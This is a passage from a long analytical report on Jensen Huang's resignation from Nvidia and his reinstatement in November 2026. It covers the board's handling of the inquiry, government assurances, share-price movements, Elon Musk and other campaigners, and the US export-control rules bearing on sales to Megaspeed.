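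An executive on limited duties keeps running the company but gives up decisions connected with the inquiry. At Nvidia those might have included export compliance, any dealings with Megaspeed's former executives, and the pay of likely witnesses. This arrangement works best when the allegation concerns one part of the business. According to *Incompetent or pragmatic?* (Forlini and Kahn, 2026), Huang had as many as 60 direct reports, so it would have been hard to keep him out of any one part.

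Partial measures can also fail to convince employees that an executive has given up power. In June 2022 Vince McMahon stepped back as chief executive of the wrestling company WWE while its directors investigated a payment to a former employee with whom he had allegedly had an affair. He kept control of the storylines and appeared on the company's television show that evening, so anyone at WWE with information about him could see that he was still powerful there.

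Leave keeps an executive out of the office and off the company's systems without judging him. He remains an employee, so the company can still require him to answer questions, and he can return with little embarrassment if the inquiry clears him. Leave suits a serious allegation that directors cannot yet assess, and it is surprising that Nvidia never announced it for Huang. The main drawbacks are that somebody else has to run the company and that witnesses will expect him back.

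Witnesses have less to fear from an executive who has resigned, but the company also loses much of its power to make him cooperate. He can decline an interview, unless the company still owes him money or shares it can withhold. Bernard Looney resigned as chief executive of BP in September 2023, after admitting that he had not been fully transparent about relationships with colleagues. BP's directors later concluded that he had knowingly misled them. They dismissed him that December, during his notice period, which cost him up to £32.4 million.

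Dismissing a chief executive before an inquiry ends commits the directors to a view of the allegations and may lead to a lawsuit. Under Delaware law, a board can dismiss a chief executive, but generally only shareholders can remove a director. Unless Huang agreed to leave, he could have kept his seat on the board that would receive Kim's findings.

### Why he left, and whether the board pushed him

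Jensen Huang's intimate relationship with Alice Huang became public on Friday 6 November. The Information's *Sex, Lies and AI Chips* reports that Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, then went to his home to ask whether a news report about it was true. Sources told Reuters that Jensen Huang had misled Teter by calling his dealings with her routine business, according to International Business Times' *Jensen Huang Misled Nvidia's Top Lawyer on Alice Huang Ties* (2026). If so, Teter is an important witness, because what Jensen Huang told him may explain why Nvidia reassured the press so confidently in October.

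According to a Bloomberg account that The Straits Times published as *Whatever. I don't care* (2026), Huang spent weeks denying the allegations of infidelity and fighting to keep his job. By the end he looked "broken and shattered" and had started using the phrases in that title.

In its Form 8-K of 12 November, Nvidia reported that the board had "accepted the resignation" the day before, effective immediately. It gave no reason. SEC rules require a company to explain a director's resignation if it results from a disagreement over how the company is run, so Nvidia presumably holds that there was no such disagreement. A dispute about whether Huang should keep his job might not count as one. The press release that day thanked him for his "immeasurable contributions" but did not quote him, as Martin (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*.

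Huang told the Senate Banking Committee under oath on 3 December that he had resigned voluntarily, citing his relationship with an Nvidia employee. The news site Semafor then reported that at least one director had urged him to resign before a key board meeting, according to Raw Story's *Insiders sharply undercut MAGA-friendly CEO's blockbuster testimony* (2026).

Both accounts can be literally true. One director's advice is not a demand from the board, and Huang still resigned even if he signed the letter because he expected to lose a vote. But he had been fighting to stay, so he probably did not leave entirely by choice. Most likely, he resigned once he saw that he had lost the directors' support. News outlets that say the board "removed" him describe the pressure reasonably well but get the legal form wrong. The minutes of the 11 November meeting and the directors' messages before it should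 show how much choice he had.

Accounts of why the directors wanted him out also differ. Harvey Jones, the new chair, told investors on 17 November that Huang had left after disclosure of personal behaviour that broke the company's standards. The next day he told employees that the directors had acted over personal conduct and a "lack of candor". The Korea Daily's *Jensen Huang — The Real Reason Behind His Nvidia Exit* (2026) reports that sources told Wired the board was troubled more by repeated dishonesty than by the affairs.

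Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, doubts this. In *Harvard Law professor* (2026), he argues that destroying so much shareholder value over consensual affairs and attempts to hide them would make little sense. He thinks the directors more likely feared that Washington would pursue the company, and conceivably them, for endangering national security. His evidence is that they took Huang back promptly once President Trump assured them that Huang posed no such risk, although the affairs and the lack of candour were unchanged.

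The timing does not prove this inference. Investors and technology executives were also pressing for Huang's return that week, and any of these pressures could have changed the directors' minds. His honesty also bears on the security question. The directors had few records of private conversations, so they depended heavily on his word that he had told Alice Huang nothing confidential. If he had misled them about the relationship, they had good reason to doubt that assurance too.

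### Eleven days under Colette Kress

Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, remained finance chief throughout. Jones said the board had "full confidence" in her and expected operations to continue without interruption. Kress held her first all-staff meeting six days after the announcement. In *Nvidia staff wait 6 days for an all-hands after Jensen Huang's exit* (Lake, 2026), a communications executive said this was too long.

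Jones seemed to rule out Huang's return. On the 17 November earnings call, he said that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO" (quoted in Kahl, 2026, *Nvidia's Board Had No Choice. That Is the Scandal*). He also rejected Huang's offer to come back. "Does not intend" leaves room for a change of mind, but most employees would have taken it to mean that Huang was gone for good.

The period between Huang's resignation and his reinstatement was the best time for Kim to interview people who had worked for Huang. Kim probably could not make much use of it, because his team had been working for only 12 days when the board voted to take Huang back, and the team was presumably still reading documents.

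The table shows how the board's public position changed.

| Date | Jensen Huang's status | What the board or its chair said about him |
|---|---|---|
| 8 November | Chief executive | Confidence in "Jensen and his leadership team" |
| 12 November | Resigned the previous day | Thanks for "immeasurable contributions" |
| 17 November | Out of office | The board "does not intend to reinstate" him |
| 18 November | Out of office | "Lack of candor" |
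| 23 November | Chief executive | "Every confidence in Jensen" |

### The board's reasons for taking him back

The directors voted on Sunday 22 November, according to Kahl, and announced the result the next morning. NVIDIA reported that the vote was unanimous. The directors had talked to Huang several times beforehand and were satisfied that he was being candid and could lead the company. They were also confident that his return posed no national-security risk, because of "input from senior levels of the United States government".

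The vote was unanimous, so it presumably included the members of the investigating committee. If so, the people who will receive Kim's findings have already declared "every confidence" in the man he is investigating. This repeats the board's mistake of 8 November. The committee's members could have abstained on the grounds that they were still waiting for evidence.

The finding about candour is the weakest of the three. It came four days after Jones told employees that Huang had not been candid, and the board cited only conversations with Huang as its basis. He may well have told the directors everything, as people often do when they have little left to hide. But directors cannot judge whether someone is being candid just by listening to him, as the McDonald's board discovered with Steve Easterbrook. They need to compare his answers with emails, travel records and other people's accounts,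 and Nvidia did not say that anyone had done this.

His later testimony made the finding look more awkward. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that "I do not recall" was the phrase lawmakers heard most from Huang on 1 December, according to *Khanna says Vance ‘has a lot to answer for’ after Huang’s testimony* (Stanciuc, 2026). This does not prove he was dishonest, since lawyers tell witnesses not to guess and someone who runs a company that size will forget a lot. Still, the directors should check whether he said he did not recall as often when he spoke to them.

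Nobody seriously disputes that Huang, who built Nvidia, can lead it. But the directors knew that when they accepted his resignation, so his ability cannot by itself explain why they reinstated him. They had since learned how investors, customers and staff reacted to losing him. That reaction is a legitimate reason to reconsider, but it is not evidence about his conduct.

### Trump, Vance and the assurance from Washington

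Politico reported that Vice President JD Vance worked closely with Trump over the weekend of 21 and 22 November to bring Huang back (cited in The News International, *JD Vance played key role in Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's reinstatement*, 2026). The two had concluded that there was too little evidence that Huang had broken the law. That Sunday, Trump wrote on his social network that reinstating Huang "would be the best thing for the Company" (Orton, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, 2026).

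Trump also dialled into a board meeting hours before the directors reinstated Huang, according to a Semafor report cited in *Vance says Nvidia CEO not under investigation, urges stronger export controls* (2026). He told CNBC that he had spoken to the board "directly and indirectly" and had "convinced" it. A White House spokesperson told Forlini and Kahn that Trump was "totally involved". Trump also called Huang twice during the crisis, so he had heard Huang's side from him.

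Speaking to employees on 24 November, Huang called the idea that Trump had brought him back "completely untrue", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Jensen Huang Says That “No Story Has Been More Tortured” than His*. It is hard to see how that can be right, because the board had acknowledged the government's input the day before. He may have meant that the directors made up their own minds, which is possible.

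Lotz's *Huang told lawmakers Vance urged Nvidia board to reinstate him* (2026) cites Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, as saying that Huang told lawmakers a week later that Vance had called the board to "assure them and convince them" to reinstate him. Huang gave a milder account in public, saying that Vance had called him and offered the government's support, according to dpa-AFX's *Huang* (2026). Vance offered to make officials available to Nvidia's directors, according to a Reuters report published by Al Bayan as *هوانغ يكشف دور فانس في عودته إلى قيادة «إنفيديا»* (2026).

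If Vance arranged for intelligence officers to answer the directors' questions, he was helping them make an informed decision, but if he telephoned to persuade them, he was lobbying a company that depends on his government for export licences. He may have done both. Khanna is a critic of the administration and was describing a closed session, so a transcript would be much better evidence than his summary.

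### What such an assurance can establish

In principle, a government assurance could be very valuable to the inquiry. US agencies had Alice Huang under surveillance and may hold intercepted messages that Kim will never see. If their analysts had reviewed this material and found no sign that she received anything from Jensen Huang, their finding would be better evidence than most of what a law firm could gather.

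Nvidia has not said that the directors received anything like this. It did not name the officials, describe what they had examined or say whether they put anything in writing. The public statements came from politicians. According to *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026), Trump wrote that the government had "no reason to believe" Huang's return posed "any risk" to national security. The board had used the same weak wording on 8 November.

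The assurance also concerned the future. Even if Huang had told Alice Huang too much in 2024, he could be a safe chief executive from then on, with the relationship exposed and everyone watching him. Trump also said that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct. That leaves open whether Huang breached his duties to the company, since a chief executive who tells a customer about an unannounced product may do so without committing a crime.

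Attorney General Todd Blanche said there was no current investigation of Huang, and Vance later said there never had been one. Supporters can reasonably take this as a good sign, but if no one in the government has investigated him, the government has less basis for its confidence than the word "assurance" implies. Gooding's *JD Vance Says Nvidia Will Play Key Role in Controlling Chip Sales* reports that Trump said on 24 November that a pardon was an option, though he did not think Huang needed one.

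Trump was also poorly placed to give the assurance. He owns Nvidia shares, and Nvidia helped pay for his ballroom. He had reportedly received the intelligence on Alice Huang and done nothing about it, so concluding that Jensen Huang was harmless would make that decision look better. He may still have been right, but the directors should have sought confirmation from career intelligence officials with no stake in the answer.

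When Trump welcomed Huang back, he urged Nvidia to continue its "thorough internal investigation" of its compliance with export controls. The reasoning could also become circular if the board relies on the government's confidence while the government waits for the board's findings.

The directors did learn from the assurance that the administration did not plan to punish Nvidia for employing Huang. This was commercially important and may be what they most wanted to know. The board would have been more accurate if it had described the assurance that way.

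### What his return means for witnesses

Huang's return may have left some witnesses worse off than if he had never resigned. Employees who expected him to stay could weigh the risk of speaking frankly. Anyone who spoke frankly between 17 and 22 November, after the chair had said Huang was not coming back, learned on the Monday that he was in charge again.

Kress is in the most difficult position. She would be an obvious witness on whether Megaspeed paid on normal terms. According to *Nvidia board shows "lack of backbone" in re-hiring Jensen Huang* (Bomey, 2026), she had reportedly clashed with Huang over some of his most aggressive financing plans. She now works for him again. Bloomberg reported that the board told senior leaders about his return only at the last minute. "I'd leave if I were her," Charles Elson, a corporate governance expert, told Bomey.

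Colleagues can also discourage witnesses. Thousands of employees called for Huang's return on an internal forum, according to Tom's Hardware's *‘Broken and shattered’ Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang surrendered during resignation meeting*. Their support seems to have been sincere, but someone with damaging information would know how unpopular sharing it might make her.

The investigating committee could reduce these problems without removing Huang again. It could require its own approval before anyone dismissed, demoted or cut the pay of a witness, and bar Huang from asking employees about their interviews. A manager outside his control could review the bonuses of people who had spoken to Kim. The announcement of his return mentioned no such protections. It promised that he would cooperate, but a chief executive can cooperate fully and still make other people nervous about being interviewed.

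### The argument over the reversal

Most of the governance specialists who commented on 23 November were harshly critical. Elson saw "a total lack of backbone" and asked whether the directors could ever again rely on what Huang told them. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of Yale said the whole board should resign. Experts quoted in CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* said the reversal raised questions about whether Nvidia would enforce its own rules.

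Sonnenfeld, Stephen Henriques and Tian (2026), in *Nvidia’s board ousted Jensen Huang for a “lack of candor”*, compared the case with earlier departures. Boeing removed Harry Stonecipher in 2005 over a consensual affair, and HP forced Mark Hurd out in 2010 for using his expense reports to hide a relationship with a contractor. Neither got his job back. Steve Jobs returned to Apple, but only after 12 years, and his departure had nothing to do with misconduct. Sam Altman's quick return to OpenAI is the nearest precedent, though most of the directors who had dismissed him left. At Nvidia, the same directors who accepted Huang's resignation reinstated him.

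Fried gives the best defence of the board. He argues that directors are supposed to serve shareholders, and that the company's rules on relationships also exist to protect shareholders. Enforcing those rules by giving up an exceptionally valuable chief executive would hurt the people they are meant to help. He expects the investigation to lead to a pay cut and a reprimand, which would hold Huang accountable with much less harm to shareholders. He thinks the directors did the right thing even if they gave in to pressure. Jeff Christian, who runs an executive search firm, similarly told Forlini and Kahn that Huang's absence was doing Nvidia more harm than his return would.

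Investors agreed with Fried that day, and Nvidia's value rose by nearly $1 trillion. But Robinson calls a rally an incomplete measure of governance, and those buying shares that morning did not have Kim's findings either. Fried's argument depends on those findings being mild. A pay cut and a reprimand would be a sensible response to the affairs, but not to a leak of confidential plans or special treatment for a customer suspected of smuggling chips. Kim was supposed to find out which of these, if any, had happened.

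The defence is therefore much stronger on Nvidia's need for Huang than on its need to have him back that Monday. A final report could take most of a year, which was too long to wait, but the directors could have asked Kim for a short interim one. In a few weeks his team might have copied Huang's phones, read his messages with Alice Huang and checked his account of the relationship against them. Huang could have advised Kress in the meantime. Shareholders would have faced some extra uncertainty, but the board would have had evidence for its statement about Huang's candour.

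Reinstating Huang while the investigation was open has also made it harder for the directors to discipline him later. Peter Jaworski, who teaches business ethics at Georgetown, asked Bomey what constraints the board could now put on Huang's behaviour. A board can normally threaten to replace a chief executive who refuses to hand over his phone or ignores its conditions, but that threat is weaker here because Huang knows these directors tried to manage without him and gave up in less than two weeks.

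## Investors, Elon Musk and other technology executives

In the two weeks before Jensen Huang's return, Nvidia lost about a third of its market value, and some of the best-known people in technology campaigned for him. Investors and campaigners showed the directors how expensive it would be to lose him, and the directors will have to decide what to do if Joon H. Kim's findings are unfavourable to him. Neither group had seen the evidence, so they could not tell the directors whether he had leaked secrets or favoured Megaspeed.

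### The share price from 9 to 24 November

Nvidia's shares fell 4.3% on Monday 9 November, the first day of trading after the board opened its investigation. More reports about Huang followed, and the company lost $450 billion of market value in the days after he admitted an affair (Lin, *Jensen Huang is out at Nvidia*, 2026).

Early reports differ on how far the shares fell on 12 November, when Nvidia announced Jensen Huang's resignation. The Associated Press put the fall at the open at 14% and NBC News at 12%, but by midday the shares were down only about 4%, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported a day earlier that the board was preparing to remove him, so many investors had probably sold already. Before the resignation, JPMorgan analysts had also warned that national security concerns made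 tighter limits on shipments to China more likely.

The larger fall came after the resignation. Nvidia was worth just under $4 trillion on the day Huang resigned and roughly $3 trillion at the close on Friday 20 November, according to Hong (2026), in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*. Over that period, the company reported that its revenue had doubled, and Harvey Jones told investors that the board did not intend to bring Huang back. Shares in other AI companies also fell, so it is hard to say how much of Nvidia's loss was due to Huang. Nolan reported that some investors feared Nvidia would do less without him to support the smaller companies that depend on it.

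On 23 November, Nvidia's shares were up 29% just before the market opened and about 34% around midday. They closed 31% higher at $164.50, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Surges 31% as Jensen Huang Returns as CEO on November 23* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Event | Share price | Approximate market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November | First trading day after the board's announcement | Down 4.3% | $4.5 trillion |
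| 12 November | Resignation announced | Down 12–14% at the open, about 4% by midday | Just under $4 trillion |
| 20 November | Last close before his return | About $125.50 | $3 trillion |
| 23 November | Reinstatement | Up 31% to $164.50 | $4 trillion |
| 24 November | Staff meeting | Down 5.9% to $155.38 | $3.8 trillion |

On 24 November, Nvidia lost about a quarter of the gain. But AMD, a rival chip designer, fell nearly 9% that day (Dina, 2026, *‘I made some terrible mistakes’*), so investors were probably selling AI companies in general rather than changing their minds about Huang. Nvidia was still worth nearly $2 trillion less than at its October peak. It had lost roughly $1 trillion of that before the board opened its investigation, and Huang's return could hardly be expected to restore that part.

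### What the rise of 23 November was worth

The closing price is enough to work out the gain in dollars:

- Friday's closing price was $164.50 ÷ 1.3105, or about $125.53.
- Each share therefore gained $164.50 − $125.53, or $38.97.
- Nvidia has roughly 24 billion shares, so its market value rose by about $38.97 × 24 billion, or $935 billion.

THISDAYLIVE's *Nvidia Stocks Surge over 30%, Gains Record $952bn* (2026) gave a slightly higher figure. Rounding the number of shares explains part of the difference. Tuesday's figures also imply that Monday's final price was nearer $165.05, which would add about $13 billion.

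The $935 billion is a reasonable rough guide to what investors thought Huang was worth to the company that day, but the true figure could be higher or lower.

It could be higher because some investors already expected him back. If on Friday they put the chance of his return at 20%, Monday's news raised it by only 80 percentage points. A gain of $935 billion would then imply that they valued Nvidia about $1.2 trillion more with him than without him.

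It could be lower because investors got other good news in the same announcement. The government's assurance made it less likely that Washington would punish Nvidia, and the search for a new chief executive was over. CoreWeave, Dell and Astera Labs, a chip company, each rose more than 20% that day, although Huang runs none of them. Investors were evidently betting on more spending across the industry as well as on Huang's talent.

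The figure also reflects the cost of losing Huang suddenly, with nobody ready to replace him. If Nvidia had prepared a successor whom investors trusted, his departure would probably have cost them much less. Huang told staff on 24 November that he does not believe in succession planning, Dina reported. The directors should overrule him on this, because it is very hard for them to act on an unfavourable report without a successor.

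None of this is evidence about the allegations. If Huang had told Alice Huang about an unannounced product in 2024, investors would still have paid more for Nvidia with him in charge, provided they thought the company would escape serious punishment. They would also have paid more if he had told her nothing, so the rise in the share price doesn't help show which happened.

The rise in Nvidia's share price on 23 November affects the directors' incentives. If they still held the shares listed in the proxy statement, Jones gained about $270 million that day, and Mark Stevens and Tench Coxe gained more than $1 billion each. This does not show that they voted for their own benefit, since every other shareholder gained in proportion. But voting the other way in a few months' time would take unusual resolve. Huang's 3.6% stake rose by about $34 billion, so the pay cut that Jesse Fried expects as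 a punishment would be almost entirely symbolic.

### Elon Musk's reactions

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, was Huang's most prominent defender. In November, after Huang admitted infidelity, people widely recirculated Musk's joke "If she's a 10, you're an asset". The joke was not about Huang. Musk posted it in October 2025, about a year before the scandal, in a discussion of alleged corporate espionage, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's 'If She's a 10, You're an Asset' Post Resurfaces* (2026).

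Musk's actual response began with a defence of Huang. By 9 November he had replied "I agree" to a post saying that Huang had done something very stupid but without malice, according to RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency. RIA Novosti quoted the exchange in Russian, so the original wording may differ slightly. The post appears to be one by Shaun Maguire, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, who also called Huang "irreplaceable for America's AI leadership". Landymore (2026), in *Jensen Huang Has Been Sacked by Nvidia*, separately reported that Musk had endorsed the post.

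On the evening of 11 November, when Huang's removal looked likely, the financial blog Zerohedge asked Musk to hire him. "That would be an honor," Musk replied. This is best read as a compliment, since he did not mention a job or a company.

On 14 November, Musk warned that Nvidia could lose important supply deals because they depended on Huang's personal relationships, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says some of Nvidia's 'critical' deals could be lost* (2026). The same weekend, news outlets reported that he had signed an open letter asking the board to reinstate Huang, his most direct appeal to the directors.

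Musk made his fullest argument on 18 November (the date given by Sing Tao Daily) at the DealBook Summit, a New York Times conference. He compared Huang's exit to the Chicago Bulls dropping Michael Jordan during a winning run. He said that Huang had spent decades getting to know suppliers in South Korea and Taiwan, and that some Nvidia employees had turned down better offers out of loyalty to him. "There's no one that can really replace Jensen," he added, according to Open Magazine's *Elon Musk Compares Jensen Huang to Michael Jordan*. Asked whether he would hire Huang, Musk said that of course he would, but that Huang was not looking for a job.

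When Nvidia announced Huang's return on 23 November, Musk replied, "The mistake has been corrected" (Constantin, 2026, *Musk, Altman, Ackman and Burry react to Jensen Huang’s Nvidia return*; Casiano, 2026, *Elon Musk issues 5-word reaction to Jensen Huang’s reinstatement*).

Musk's best point is about suppliers. Nvidia relies on other companies to make the chips it designs, and a supplier with too many orders may well favour an old friend. He probably overstated the danger, because those suppliers earn a great deal from Nvidia and would have had good reason to keep Colette Kress happy. If Huang's friendships determine some of Nvidia's most important deals, as Musk's argument implies, Kim has more reason to check thoroughly how one relationship affected Megaspeed's orders.

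### Musk's interest in Nvidia

Musk is a large Nvidia customer. In March he wrote that Tesla and SpaceX AI expected to keep buying the company's chips in large quantities, Lin reported. Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, once described a dinner at which he and Musk begged Huang to sell them more chips. SpaceX and Nvidia are also working together on computing infrastructure for space.

Musk is trying to rely less on Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says it ‘would be an honor’* listed three projects Huang could have worked on for Musk: a planned chip-making venture called Terafab, graphics processors that SpaceX plans to make, and Tesla's own AI chips.

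Musk is an Nvidia customer and benefits from the company being stable and led by a friend who can decide who gets scarce chips. But he is also a future competitor who might have gained from Nvidia's troubles, especially if Huang had joined him. His support for Huang's return therefore went against one of his interests, which makes his sincerity somewhat more believable. He has also never hidden the friendship. But knowing Huang as a friend and supplier doesn't let him know what Huang told Alice Huang in private.

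### Other founders and investors

The open letter had more than 158,000 signatures by 15 November, according to The Straits Times' *Musk, Uber co-founder join call for Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia* (2026), and it later passed 175,000. The organisers counted more than 7,500 current Nvidia employees among the signatories, but Evertiq's *Open letter demands Nvidia’s board bring back Jensen Huang* (2026) pointed out that nobody can verify the signatures. The directors therefore could not tell how many signatories worked for Nvidia or owned its shares.

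The signatories wanted Huang back "while an independent investigation establishes the facts", and argued that he deserved "due process, not mob justice", a phrase TechRadar used in the title *'Jensen deserves due process, not mob justice'*. Their objection to condemning him as a traitor on the word of anonymous officials was fair. But paid leave would also have given him due process, and the directors could object to conduct he had admitted without first resolving the spying allegation.

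Other campaigners had more specific reasons:

- Tim Sweeney, who runs the games company Epic Games, credited Huang with leading Nvidia from gaming graphics to AI supercomputers. He compared dismissing him to Apple's firing of Steve Jobs.
- Bill Ackman, the founder of the investment firm Pershing Square, said the board was not acting in shareholders' best interest.
- Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital and Gavin Baker of Atreides, both technology investors, wrote a letter asking the board to bring Huang back.
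- Travis Kalanick, a co-founder of Uber, promised to call for a staff walkout outside Nvidia's headquarters with a "wafer-encrusted megaphone".

Kalanick was at least partly joking about the megaphone, but a walkout would have seriously threatened Nvidia, which depends on its engineers. After Huang returned, Kalanick posted a picture of the megaphone and said he would save it for another day.

Paul Graham, who founded the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on Friday 20 November that he had never known the technology world to be "more unanimous about anything". He added that everyone in the industry except the board thought the board had made a huge mistake, and that the directors were "not in tech". This is unfair, since Jones ran Synopsys and Stevens and Coxe are technology investors. Graham was probably right that most founders he knew agreed with him, but founders have an obvious reason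 to dislike the idea that a board can remove one of them.

Landymore suggested that technology leaders were also motivated by an awareness of how much they owed to Huang's chips and Nvidia's money. Sam Altman, who also welcomed Huang's return, runs OpenAI, which needs huge numbers of those chips, and had himself come back to the company after its board removed him. The campaigners' arguments may still be right, but their enthusiasm, though good evidence that Huang is valuable to the industry, is very weak evidence that he did nothing wrong.

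### Those who disagreed

The technology world was less united than Graham thought. Some Nvidia employees opposed Huang's return, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk signs petition to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO*.

Bill George, a former chief executive of the medical-device company Medtronic, argued that the campaigners had misunderstood why Huang left. In *What a tiny chorus of the 'Bring Back Jensen' tech bros* (2026), he argued that the directors had finally recognised a national security problem after neglecting it, and he rejected the idea that they had given in to a "woke mob" over Huang's private life. If George is right, praising Huang's record as chief executive does not address whether he was a security risk.

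The Straits Times reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, wanted a "dramatic shake-up" at Nvidia and an outsider to run the company because of concerns about chip smuggling. A week later, the president helped bring Huang back, so the directors were hearing different things from the same administration.

Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, said after the reversal that the board looked weaker and more "craven" than he had thought. Like the campaigners, he was not neutral, as he had disclosed a bet against Nvidia in 2025.

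Jeremy Roberts, a research director at the advisory firm Infotech, told Hong that the board was in effect tolerating an executive "who misleads them". He asked what would happen if Huang had not disclosed everything, and the campaigners had no good answer.

### Whether the campaign moved the directors

Ackman credited public opinion for Huang's reinstatement, writing on 23 November, "The wisdom of the crowd prevails." The board instead cited its meetings with Huang and the government's input, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia restores Jensen Huang as president and CEO, shares jump 32.7%* (2026). Huang told staff that the directors had "gathered facts" and evaluated the entire situation.

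The timing suggests that the letter alone did not persuade the board. It already had more than 158,000 signatures when Jones told investors on 17 November that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang. By the time the directors voted five days later, the shares had fallen further, more executives had joined in, and President Trump had called for Huang's return.

The campaign may have influenced the board through Trump. According to Inquisitr, he wrote on 12 November that only Tim Cook, who left Apple in September, could replace Huang. Ten days later he wanted Huang in the job. In the meantime, business leaders whose opinions he values had insisted that Huang was irreplaceable, which could easily have helped change his mind. No public evidence confirms that it did, and the falling stock market might have had the same effect.

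Steve Sosnick, chief strategist at the broker Interactive Brokers, told Reuters it would be "impossible to know" how far shareholders or the administration had intervened. Outsiders cannot tell at the moment, but the directors' messages, call records and minutes from 17 to 22 November should show who contacted them and what they discussed. If they mostly discussed the share price and Nvidia's suppliers, the directors were listening to investors, as they should. It would be much more serious if a large customer or shareholder urged them to limit the investigation as well as to reinstate Huang, and the investigating committee should ask every director whether that happened.

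## Megaspeed, chip smuggling and export controls

Whether Nvidia broke export law by selling to Megaspeed is a separate question from whether Jensen Huang favoured Megaspeed. To answer the first question, Joon H. Kim's team has to establish where the chips went and what the law required of Nvidia when it sold them.

### Which chips need a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, classifies AI chips mainly by a score called total processing performance. The score is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the chip behind much of the AI boom of 2023 and 2024, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. Any chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for export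 to China. Some slower chips also need one if they have high performance for their area, because a buyer could otherwise link many of them together.

A January 2026 Commerce Department rule relaxed the export policy for mid-range chips. Officials now review applications case by case if a chip has a performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. They review applications for anything faster with a presumption of denial.

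| Nvidia chip | Approximate score | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | Treatment for China under the January 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Below the threshold, but has needed a licence since April 2025 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Case by case |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of refusal |

The licences require an independent American laboratory to test the chips and the seller to certify that US customers will not face shortages. For each product, the seller may not send China more than half the total computing power it supplies to US customers. Commerce consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy on applications. Nvidia still leaves Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast, so it is evidently not counting on many licences or orders.

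Megaspeed bought its chips under much looser rules, because Nvidia generally needed no licence to sell to a company in Singapore or Malaysia. The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that would have required licences for most of the world, but the Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply.

Since November 2023, sellers of controlled chips have needed a licence for a buyer almost anywhere if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. Nvidia therefore needed a licence for every sale of these chips to Megaspeed if the company had a Chinese parent, but not if it was really Singaporean.

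### What a seller must check

A seller does not have to prove that a buyer is honest, but it cannot ignore warning signs. The Commerce Department's regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability that something is true. Officials can infer knowledge from a seller's conscious disregard of the facts, so telling sales staff not to ask questions does not protect a company. If a seller knows, in this sense, that a buyer will pass chips to China without a licence, the sale is illegal even if no licence is needed to export them to the buyer's own country.

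Commerce calls the warning signs "red flags", and its general guidance has long listed buyers with little business background among them. In May 2025 it published advice specifically for chip sellers, warning them about customers that started buying advanced chips only after controls began in October 2022, and about data centres without enough power or cooling for the equipment they had ordered. A seller that sees a red flag has to look into it, and can proceed if it finds a satisfactory explanation. Otherwise it has to hold off.

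Megaspeed was a new customer in this sense, but so were many honest companies that rushed into AI computing in 2023. Checking its data centres would have revealed more, because a power supply large enough for thousands of chips is hard to fake.

### Remote access

A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip can often rent remote access to one, using it over a network from another country. Commerce has generally treated this as a service rather than an export, because no equipment crosses a border. In a May 2025 policy statement, it warned that a supplier may need a licence if it knows that a customer will use the chips to train AI for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction. Ordinary commercial use by a Chinese company is usually lawful.

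Chinese engineers can also use Nvidia chips abroad, without anyone smuggling them. In March 2025, engineers flew from China to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips there, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

In his opening remarks on 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, mentioned smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access together, according to Hendrix's transcript. He spoke of companies using them to "evade or outright violate" the controls, wording that allows for both legal loopholes and crimes. Kim will also have to distinguish between the two. If Chinese companies rented Megaspeed's chips, this may have undermined the purpose of the controls without breaking them.

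### Megaspeed's owners and money

Megaspeed began in 2015 as the Singapore arm of the games company 7Road. Swiftdata, which was formed in October 2023, bought it that November, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Tan Yong Peng, a Singapore citizen, became a director of Swiftdata on 31 October and of Megaspeed less than two weeks later.

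Commerce announced its rule on Chinese headquarters on 17 October 2023, and the rule took effect on 17 November. Megaspeed therefore passed to a Singaporean owner just as Chinese ownership became a serious obstacle to buying Nvidia's chips. The timing could be a coincidence, or the sale could be an honest reorganisation, since a company may change owners to comply with a new rule. But the sale would have had little legal effect if control of the company had not changed.

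There is now good evidence that Alice Huang kept control of Megaspeed. *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), a statement issued by Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs on 12 November, described her as the company's "then-CEO, Chairperson, and one of the key controllers" during an inquiry that began in 2025. US officials interviewed her as chief executive that June. Both accounts contradict the company filings, which list only Tan and a company secretary as officers.

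Alice Huang's control of Megaspeed does not by itself make it a Chinese company under the rule. She is a Hong Kong resident, but the rule concerns where companies have their headquarters, not where individuals live. The location of the other managers may matter more. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, wrote in an October 2025 letter published by his office that Megaspeed's executives were mostly based in China and that its chief executive was James Tan, a Singaporean living in Shanghai. If its managers ran Megaspeed from China, prosecutors could argue that its real headquarters were there, whatever its registered address.

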